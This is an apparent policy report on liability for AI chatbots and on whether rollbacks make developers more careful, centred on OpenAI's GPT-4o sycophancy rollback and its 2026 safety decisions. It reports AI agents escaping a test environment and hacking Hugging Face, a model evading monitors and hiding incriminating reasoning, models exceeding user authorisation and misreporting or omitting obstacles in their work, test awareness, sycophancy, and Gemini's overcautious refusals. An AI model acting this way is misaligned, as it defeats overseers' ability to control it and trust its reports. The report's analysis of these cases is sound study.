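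Daughety and Reinganum use a similar model and acknowledge that it simplifies by assuming the company learns of the danger before anyone is hurt. Real companies usually learn from the complaints of people who have already been hurt. A chatbot developer, for example, may not discover a fault until it has harmed many users. A later warning can't help those users, so precaution is more valuable than the model implies.

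More liability doesn't always make companies take more care before release. *Ex ante Investment, Ex post Remedy, and Product Liability* (Chen and Hua, 2010) describes two opposing effects of heavier liability. It leads the company to recall more bad products, which reduces the benefit of preventing defects. But it also reassures customers, so the company sells more and gains more from making each unit safe. As liability rises from nothing to full compensation, care before sale can first rise and then fall. Full liability still tends to be best when a bad product could do customers a great deal of harm.

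Customers may also ignore a recall. *Product Recall and Liability* (Hua, 2011) examines whether a company should still be liable to those who do. If it is, it may recall too seldom, because a recall doesn't reduce what it owes to people who keep the product. If a recall ends its liability, more customers return the product, which is expensive for the company. Hua finds that ending liability may or may not lead to more recalls. Ignored recalls would be a problem for the developer of an open-weight model, but not for a developer that hosts its own chatbot.

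Two older models that Spier summarises give more support to the deterrence hypothesis. In Welling's 1991 model, a company stays in business for a long time and can earn customers' trust by admitting defects, which increases its later sales. In Marino's 1997 model, a regulator inspects products and can order a recall as punishment, and this threat makes companies design safer products. Recalls seem to increase care when a regulator uses them as a penalty but reduce it when a company uses them to limit its own losses, and most AI rollbacks have been the developer's own choice.

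### What American law requires after a sale

American courts seldom recognised a duty to warn customers after a sale until 1998, when the American Law Institute, an influential body of judges, lawyers and professors, included one in its *Restatement* of product liability law. Under section 10, a seller should give a warning if four conditions hold:

- It knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
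- It can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about the danger.
- It can reach them with a warning that they can act on.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the trouble of warning them.

More than 30 states have since adopted some version of this duty, according to Spier. A chatbot developer would have difficulty arguing that warning users was too much trouble, since most of them have accounts and can be shown a message when they next log in. That argument is stronger when people use a model through another company's app or have downloaded it.

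Courts are much less willing to require a recall. Bexis (2024), writing on a defence lawyers' blog, cites *Adams v. Genie Industries*, a 2010 lift truck case in which New York's highest court rejected a duty to recall or modify a product after selling it. Under the *Restatement*, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government orders the recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly.

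A company that recalls its product can still be liable for the original defect. Ben-Shahar explains that courts ask whether the product was unreasonably unsafe before the recall, and a recall can't change that, although US courts generally won't accept later safety measures as proof of earlier fault. A developer that rolled back a harmful chatbot after four days could therefore still face claims for the harm the chatbot did before the rollback. This limits moral hazard, because the developer avoids liability only for the harm that the rollback prevents.

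### Is a chatbot a product?

Strict product liability generally doesn't cover services or ideas, so AI companies have argued that a chatbot's replies are more like speech than a defective product.

The best-known ruling so far came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it gave developers good reason to think juries might judge their design choices.

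In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed on 26 August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Their complaint alleges that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests of its GPT-4o model to one week to launch before Google announced a new version of Gemini. It also alleges that OpenAI could automatically block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says the chatbot urged Adam more than 100 times to seek help.

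If a jury believed the claim about testing, it would be strong evidence of negligence, but it matters less to the strict liability claim. As *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains, the Raines argue that ChatGPT was defective because it was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. A developer could lose on that ground even after a year of testing, so it has a reason to run tests that find real problems rather than tests that merely look thorough in court.

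The case is now part of a group of suits against OpenAI. In early 2026 a San Francisco judge, Stephen Murphy, agreed to coordinate 12 suits and paused them until a trial judge could take over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) puts the number at 13. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Five of the eight cases described in the request for coordination involve the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

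Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that a federal judge refused to pause a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI while the state cases went ahead. In a Florida case about a mass shooting at a university in April 2025, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

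These suits may already be influencing developers, but they are weak evidence that developers take more care before release. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve in a product already in use. The suit came 15 months after GPT-4o's launch, so a developer may wait more than a year to learn the legal consequences of a rushed release.

### When a state sues

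State governments can avoid some of the problems that individual victims face. On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for negligence, strict liability and deceptive practices, among other things. The state seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

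California followed with a suit against OpenAI on 16 November over a July 2026 incident in which the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. The state wants a judge to order changes and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky.

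Penalties like these generally don't require the state to prove how much each person lost. If a court found a million violations, California's penalty would be $2.5 billion, even if few users could have won a case on their own. That could raise the developer's private cost much closer to the social cost, or well above it. Developers can't easily predict the total because it depends on what the court counts as one violation.

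The California case is unusual because the harm happened during testing, before any release. The state alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from its models while experimenting with them, and used an insecure environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during tests. A victory for California would give developers a strong reason to make their test environments more secure. It might also tempt some to skip the most dangerous tests, which often reveal what a model can do.

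OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has run into the same problem. It said that since the break-in it had published a technical report and an independent report, and strengthened the safeguards on its research systems. It took these steps before the state sued, so the lawsuit itself can't have caused them, although the attorney general's investigation may have helped prompt them.

Florida alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. Cases like this could lead developers to act on warnings, or to avoid putting them in writing. Daughety and Reinganum describe research showing that if companies must disclose what they know about a product, they may choose not to find out. Strict liability reduces this risk because a company that must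 pay for harm whether or not it knew of the danger gains nothing from ignorance, and can use the information to avoid accidents.

### Europe's new rules on software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, imposes strict liability for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly defines software as a product, including AI systems and cloud software, so European courts won't have to repeat the argument in *Garcia*. It exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

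An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They don't have to show that the developer was careless. Damage includes physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of personal data. The directive also makes cases easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect or its effects when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true.

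The rules on updates matter most for rollbacks. Under the previous directive, from 1985, a manufacturer could avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence if the manufacturer still controls the product and the defect comes from an update or from the lack of a needed safety update. A developer that hosts its own chatbot controls it for as long as it runs, so the developer would be liable for a harmful update in the same way as for a harmful launch, and could also be liable for failing to fix a known danger.

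As in America, a developer that rolled back a release would still owe compensation for the harm already done. This resembles strict liability in Spier's model. When customers can't judge a product's safety, strict liability in that model is likely to encourage more care than a duty to warn. But a developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defence. The directive also doesn't cover purely financial losses, or harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

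Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government approved a bill in December 2025. A directive doesn't by itself let one private party sue another, so in a country that misses the deadline, an injured person would have to rely on existing law, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can. Chatbots already on the market will mostly stay under the old rules until their developers change them enough for the law to treat them as new products. Developers release new models so often that few chatbots should stay under the old rules for long.

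## Did rolling back GPT-4o change how OpenAI releases models?

OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases within days of rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025, and it has kept several of those promises. In September 2026 it cancelled a major model partly because of deception, one of the problems it had promised to treat as a reason not to launch. But a much more alarming failure during testing two months earlier probably explains more of OpenAI's caution than the rollback does.

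### The update and its rollback

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, and all users had it by the end of Friday. Staff monitored feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI later admitted that it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

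Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first users to get the update had it for about five days, including roughly three before OpenAI acted.

### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI improves its chatbots partly through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A signal might measure whether an answer is correct, safe or popular. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably rewarded flattery.

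OpenAI combined the new signal with other changes, including some to how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings score them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings make up 10% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.63. If they make up 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.69 to 0.64. Several changes that each shift the balance slightly can cause a problem that none would cause alone.

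Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, tried it on a small share of users, and had experienced staff chat with it. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these mostly covered deliberate misuse. OpenAI had tests for deception and hallucination (stating false things as fact), but used them more to track progress than to block releases. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

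Automated test results for the GPT-4o update were generally good, and the users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI chose to launch rather than hold back a popular update because of a few people's impressions, and a week later called this "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and user trials more weight than the testers' judgement.

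Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it launched the update because it knew it could roll it back, although a company would be unlikely to admit that. In its account, OpenAI misread its evidence. It needed a different kind of test, since a longer trial with more users might not have helped. Users were rating the model highly for the same quality that made it harmful.

### What OpenAI promised

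On 2 May 2025 OpenAI set out how it would change its process. It promised to:

- treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them precisely and users liked the model
- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- improve its automated tests and user trials, and check more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec, its published rules for their behaviour
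- give more weight to the judgement of hands-on testers
- let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before launch
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In a shorter account a few days earlier, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when training its models.

The promise about blocking launches matters most, because a launch-blocking test can force a company to accept a delay it doesn't want. The other promises mainly give the company more information. OpenAI already had a warning from its testers in April 2025 and released the update anyway.

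### Which of the smaller promises it kept

OpenAI now publishes much more about small updates. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the changes to be subtle. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, it published a report with mental-health tests and, for the first time, a dedicated set of tests for users under 18. Its *Deployment safety* page also lists separate documents for October 2026 updates to two of its cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

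OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 (its report on the model's safety) did not cover the more powerful Pro version. Outsiders also can't count changes that OpenAI doesn't announce. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of how chatbots respond to people with delusional ideas, compared tests run on the same 14 prompts in August and October 2025. GPT-4o behaved much the same both times, but the results for GPT-5 reversed completely. OpenAI may have changed GPT-5 between the tests, or 14 prompts may be too few to give reliable results.

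OpenAI has also improved its tests. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 included scores for sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance, and OpenAI checks every reply. It also describes a trial of the model on more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, to predict how it would misbehave at work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all of these tests.

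Long conversations matter in testing because a model can start well and become sycophantic later. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) found that 94% of the sycophantic failures it identified came after the model's first reply, so a test that scored only that reply would have missed them.

OpenAI's promises about testers and volunteers are harder to check. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and kept testing it before a wider release. But it had promised an alpha phase only "in some cases", so almost any record would be consistent with that promise. Only people inside the company know whether it now listens when a tester has a bad feeling about a model.

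### Are the newer models less sycophantic?

If the rollback made OpenAI more careful about sycophancy, its later models should flatter people less, and they do seem to. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* found that GPT-5 pushed back more in ChatGPT than GPT-4o did and was less sycophantic. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per reply, and it agreed or flattered more often than it pushed back.

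OpenAI's newer models were among the better performers in tests of sycophancy from September 2026. Pulipaka and colleagues had an AI model play a user who pressed a chatbot for agreement or praise over five messages. Failures included giving way without good reason and flattering the user. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a more stubborn simulated user, who insisted on a false claim or a stereotype for up to 25 turns, and counted a failure only when the chatbot endorsed the claim outright.

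| Test | OpenAI's model | Failures | Other companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure for agreement or praise, five messages | GPT-6 Astra | 27.4% | 26.2% to 64.4% |
| False claim, within five turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 42% to 51% |
| False claim, within 25 turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 74% to 97% |
| Stereotype, within 25 turns | GPT-5.6 Terra | 20% | 21% to 62% |

For the tests by Tang and colleagues, the table includes only the commercial models. The figures show that sycophancy is far from solved, but they don't measure how often people encounter it in ordinary use, because the researchers in both studies designed their conversations to be difficult.

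Pulipaka and colleagues also found that telling OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its sycophancy from 27.4% to 3.1%. But failures in which the model ignored or misdescribed what users had shared about themselves rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and warmth cut sycophancy to 8.2% without making the model colder. The researchers had tuned that prompt to their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Still, the result suggests that OpenAI could reduce sycophancy further without losing the warmth that users missed when it removed GPT-4o.

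The rollback may have contributed to the improvement, but comparisons with other companies make this uncertain. xAI's Grok 4.6 had a slightly lower rate of sycophancy than GPT-6 Astra, although it was by far the coldest model in the test. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) placed GPT-5.4 in the middle of its range, behind Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) rated 102 models from 17 companies by how many points each made for and against what a user was already inclined to do. It found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. About 74% of the models were less sycophantic than the average of GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. Because those two are averaged, the result doesn't show how much less sycophantic GPT-5.2 was than GPT-4o, but it does show that many models did well by this measure without their developers having gone through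 OpenAI's rollback.

### The pause and delay in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company then slowed its research. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools on its research computers, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release, and held back its largest planned training run for longer.

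On 7 August OpenAI announced that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its Preparedness Framework, the rules for dangerous capabilities that the company first published in 2023. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI might be the first leading AI company to commit to slowing one of its own models because of such concerns.

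The delay was short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the Critical level and that OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown. It initially limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

But OpenAI says the new precautions caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It now uses automated systems to watch for dangerous behaviour by its advanced models, and estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. If the systems detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, or they are expected to pause the work.

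OpenAI also used the break-in to design new tests. In one, it gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier target they were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked the planted target in about 55% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

These results are encouraging, but six days after the launch, OpenAI added a note to the system card that finding no failures in such tests doesn't establish that the model will behave well elsewhere. OpenAI also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to. OpenAI released it anyway because it judged that the model was less likely to break the rules in the first place.

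### The cancelled model

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said it did worse than the previous model on two evaluations (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One measured whether the model did only what users had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done.

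This is the best evidence that OpenAI kept its main promise. In early 2025 it used its deception tests mostly to track progress, but this time a poor result on a similar test stopped a launch. The model also had commercial value. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI expected the model to be a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help.

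Canceling it was easier for OpenAI, however, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for less than a month and the company had released GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before. Customers would have to wait only for the next improvement, which came seven weeks later. The decision would have been harder if a rival had been taking OpenAI's customers and no replacement had been close to ready.

The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, also makes it harder to tell how strict the new standard is. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, has a section on "blocker deception", which seems to mean not mentioning an obstacle that stopped the model from finishing its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

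OpenAI cancelled one model that was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting its actions, but released GPT-6.2, which was also worse in at least one respect. The two decisions could be consistent, since GPT-6.2's decline may have been smaller and OpenAI may have found no similar problem with its respect for users' limits. But a test that can block a launch needs a threshold, and outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI applied the same one to both models without knowing the threshold and each model's score.

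### Why did OpenAI become more cautious?

The GPT-4o rollback, the July break-in, lawsuits, political pressure and more dangerous models could each explain OpenAI's caution in 2026. Because they overlap, timing alone can't fully separate their effects, but some are more plausible explanations for particular decisions than others.

The July break-in is the best explanation for the training pause. OpenAI gives it as a reason, the pause followed soon after, and the new controls addressed the weaknesses the break-in exposed. Neither *Pacing model development* nor *Path to Astra* mentions GPT-4o or sycophancy. The break-in is evidence that a company can learn from failure, but not that rollbacks make it careful, because it happened before any release and OpenAI could not undo the harm to another company by restoring an older model.

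OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in large part because its models had become more dangerous. Its framework, first published more than a year before the GPT-4o rollback, required stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* reports that the company had already tightened its controls in June 2026, when its models neared the top threshold for biological risk. Anthropic also released a safer version of its most capable hacking model that June and called itself "deliberately more conservative". Both companies took these steps before the break-in, so at least some of the caution came from what the models could do.

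Growing political pressure also gave OpenAI good reason to show that it could restrain itself. The Trump administration was working on a process for evaluating models before release, and a White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay to Astra. A page from Rep. Lieu's office describes calls in Congress for new safeguards after the security incidents, including an AI Kill Switch Act. In May, OpenAI (2026) had published a framework explaining how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the EU.

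But companies responded differently to political pressure. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training if its models became too powerful for it to control. It argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards. After OpenAI's pause, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Every major AI lab had recently reported security incidents, but only OpenAI responded with this kind of pause, perhaps because its incident was so serious.

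The lawsuits over suicides and delusions are a more likely explanation for OpenAI's new tests covering teenage users and long emotional conversations than for the training pause. They could also have made executives more nervous about releasing any model with a known fault. OpenAI's public accounts are poor evidence of the lawsuits' influence, because a company being sued has good reason not to say the lawsuits made it safer.

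The rollback is most relevant to the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. In May 2025 OpenAI said deception and unreliability could block a launch, and Astra failed on closely related behaviour. But the timing makes the rollback less likely to be the main cause. In September 2026, 16 months later, OpenAI was still describing its blocking alignment tests as new, and it had introduced them after the break-in. Those tests controlled when staff could use a model, so OpenAI may have had other tests for public releases earlier. Even so, if the rollback alone had been enough to make OpenAI block launches over deception, it would probably have had little need to add such tests in the summer of 2026.

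The rollback may have affected later releases more by setting a precedent than by shocking the company. OpenAI had publicly admitted that it was wrong to overrule its testers, so staff who wanted to stop GPT-6.1 Astra could cite that admission, though nobody outside the company can check whether they did.

Counting cancelled models wouldn't show whether the rollback changed OpenAI's decisions either. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra because its cancellation became news, but OpenAI could have shelved other models before April 2025 without the public knowing. A list of every model the company considered releasing, with its test results and the reasons for each decision, would be much more informative. The clearest evidence that OpenAI learned from GPT-4o would be an otherwise popular update that it held back only because of sycophancy.

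### Who should check these decisions?

In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, several researchers welcomed the cancellation but didn't want such decisions to depend on OpenAI alone. Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that anyone would debate the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the available information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

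Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight of how companies make these choices. He noted OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by problems with scope and authorisation. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield went further and called for enforceable, government-led rules. "The more AI companies talk about slowing down, the less change we see," he said.

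OpenAI also supports common standards, but through a voluntary effort. In September 2026 it promised to work on this with other leading developers, "with or without government support". But a company can leave a voluntary scheme when a delay becomes too expensive. Barez also worried that companies might capture regulation for their own benefit, even if outsiders did the testing.

Outside testers already measure sycophancy in public models, but they can't test a model that a company never releases. To check the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, they would need access before launch, the test results and the threshold OpenAI used. They would also have to allow for models that recognise when someone is testing them. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz expects it to make test results more misleading over time.

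Some of the tests would have to be secret, even from the developer. Barez warned that training a model to pass a test it has failed doesn't necessarily fix the underlying problem. Pulipaka and colleagues have a similar concern about their own test for sycophancy. If a developer used its scoring system as a reward signal, the model would learn to give answers that score well, much as GPT-4o learned to give answers that pleased the people rating them.

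## Did other companies that withdrew a chatbot avoid repeating the failure?

Most companies that withdrew a chatbot later repeated the failure. Between 2016 and early 2026, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Scatter Lab and xAI withdrew or restricted seven well-known chatbots and features. In five cases, the company had a similar failure within two years of offering something comparable again. Google and Scatter Lab avoided a repeat, and both spent months rebuilding the product before bringing it back. Seven cases is a small sample, and the count depends heavily on what qualifies as a repeat.

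### What counts as a similar failure

In this section, a failure is similar if the same company's chatbot or image tool produces the same kind of harmful material, and the company admits it or a news organisation documents it. The definition leaves out most bad replies because any chatbot with millions of users will eventually produce something embarrassing. It doesn't require the same cause, since companies rarely publish enough to compare causes.

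The two years start when the company next offers the public a comparable product, or when it restricts the product if the product stayed available. Scatter Lab, a South Korean start-up, kept its chatbot offline for 21 months, so counting from the withdrawal would have left only three months in which it could repeat the failure.

| Product and release | Time until withdrawal or restriction | What prompted it | What the company said it changed | Similar failure within two years? |
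|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Tay, March 2016 | 16 hours | Racist and antisemitic posts | Promised to limit misuse; its next chatbot avoided politics and religion | Yes, but milder (2017) |
| Scatter Lab's Lee Luda, December 2020 | 19 days | Hateful remarks and leaked personal data | New model, new training data, penalties for abusive users | None widely reported |
| Meta's Galactica, November 2022 | 3 days | Invented science | Removed the public demonstration | Yes (2024) |
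| Microsoft's Bing chat, February 2023 | 10 days | Threats and declarations of love | Limited the length of conversations | Yes (2024) |
| Google's Gemini images of people, February 2024 | 3 weeks | Historically inaccurate images | New image model, more testing | None widely reported |
| xAI's Grok update, July 2025 | 16 hours | Praise for Hitler | Removed old instructions, published the new ones | Yes (2025) |
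| xAI's Grok image editing, December 2025 | About 2 weeks | Sexualised images of real people | Limited it to paying users, then blocked some edits | Yes (2026) |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat for minors, 2022 | About 3 years | Suicides, lawsuits and public pressure | Closed it to under-18s, added age checks | Too early to tell |

### Why fixing the last failure may not prevent the next

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and users soon baited it into posting racist messages. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice-president, took full responsibility but said the company could not predict every misuse "without learning from mistakes", as Oh quotes him in *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics*. That comes close to treating the public as testers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, sent the team an encouraging email, so the failure doesn't seem to have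 hurt the team's standing in the company much.

Microsoft released its next chatbot, Zo, that December with a filter meant to keep it from discussing politics or religion. The filter did not fully solve the problem, since Zo told a BuzzFeed reporter in July 2017 that the Quran was "very violent". The filter also made Zo less useful, because Zo tended to shut down harmless conversations that mentioned Jews or Muslims.

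Microsoft was more careful with Bing's chatbot in February 2023, and at first offered it only to a limited group. In long conversations, the chatbot threatened some users and told a *New York Times* journalist that it loved him and he should leave his wife. Microsoft kept it running but limited conversations to five exchanges, because it had found that very long ones could confuse the model. It began relaxing the limit within days. A year later the same product, by then called Copilot, told a user who claimed to have post-traumatic stress disorder that it didn't care whether they lived or died. Microsoft strengthened its safeguards and said some users had deliberately written prompts to get around them.

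Google's failure came partly from precaution. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), a Google executive explains that the company had tuned Gemini to avoid problems seen in earlier image generators and to show a range of people. The tuning made no exception for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, such as those for particular historical settings. Over time, the model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. A company that corrects strongly for one kind of failure can cause another if it tests only for the first.

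Google promised to test Gemini extensively before restoring its images of people. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI division, expected this to take a few weeks, but it took six months. In August 2024 Google brought the feature back for paying users first, with a new image model and a ban on realistic pictures of identifiable people and of children. Keeping a popular feature off for six months is much better evidence of care than an apology. But in May 2024, while the feature was still off, Google launched AI summaries of search results that included advice to put glue on pizza, and it soon had to scale them back. The search team doesn't seem to have applied whatever Google learned from Gemini's images.

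Meta's Galactica was meant to help scientists, but it invented papers and wrote confident nonsense. Meta took down the public demo in November 2022 and left the model available to researchers. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up but became very popular. Meta could reasonably have concluded that its mistake was presenting Galactica as a source of scientific knowledge rather than releasing a model that invents facts. Meta gave only approved researchers its next major language model, LLaMA, but let almost anyone download the successor five months later. In July 2024 its assistant, Meta AI, denied that a gunman had tried to assassinate Donald Trump.

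Character.AI tried several milder remedies before it withdrew anything. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) records that after the first lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, the company said it had hired leaders for content policy and for trust and safety, and more safety engineers. It then introduced a separate model for teenagers. In October 2025, a year after the suit, it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November. It said they made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban probably hurt its business less than a similar ban would hurt a company with mostly young customers.

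A ban removes the whole activity, so the company doesn't need to understand why some conversations went wrong. But it depends on the age checks and doesn't protect vulnerable adults. Character.AI's ban may have influenced its rival Meta, which stopped teenagers from using its own AI characters in January 2026. However, Meta was under pressure over its own chatbots' conversations with children, so it could easily have acted without Character.AI's example.

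### How Scatter Lab rebuilt Lee Luda

Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student, on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020. It had trained Luda on more than 10 billion messages from KakaoTalk, South Korea's main messaging app. People had uploaded these to Science of Love, another Scatter Lab app, to find out how much their partners liked them. The partners hadn't agreed to this, and many users didn't know the company would use the messages to build a chatbot.

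The company's chief executive, Kim Jong-youn, explained in 채 (2021), in *[INTERVIEW] Lee Lu-da 2.0* that it had tested Luda with some 2,000 people for about six months before launch and banned offensive words that came up in their conversations. But about 820,000 people then used Luda, and they found many ways to provoke it that the testers hadn't. A list of banned words also can't stop a chatbot from expressing contempt in ordinary language.

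Within a week of the launch, users of a male-dominated forum were sharing instructions for sexual conversations with Luda. It also made hateful remarks about lesbians and disabled people, among others, and gave out what seemed to be real names, addresses and bank details. Oh reports that Scatter Lab published a defensive statement on 8 January 2021 and suspended the service only after the complaints about privacy. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* dates the announcement of the suspension to 11 January. Kim claimed that 19 of about 20 controversial screenshots had been altered. But there was also evidence of the privacy problem on the code-sharing site GitHub, where the company had posted 100 KakaoTalk messages that contained more than 20 real names.

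Scatter Lab had no earlier version of Luda to restore, so the withdrawal left the company without its main new product. Four days later it decided to discard Luda's database and the model trained on it, according to Koo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. In April 2021 the privacy regulator ordered the company to pay 103.3 million won, about $90,000, for misusing personal information.

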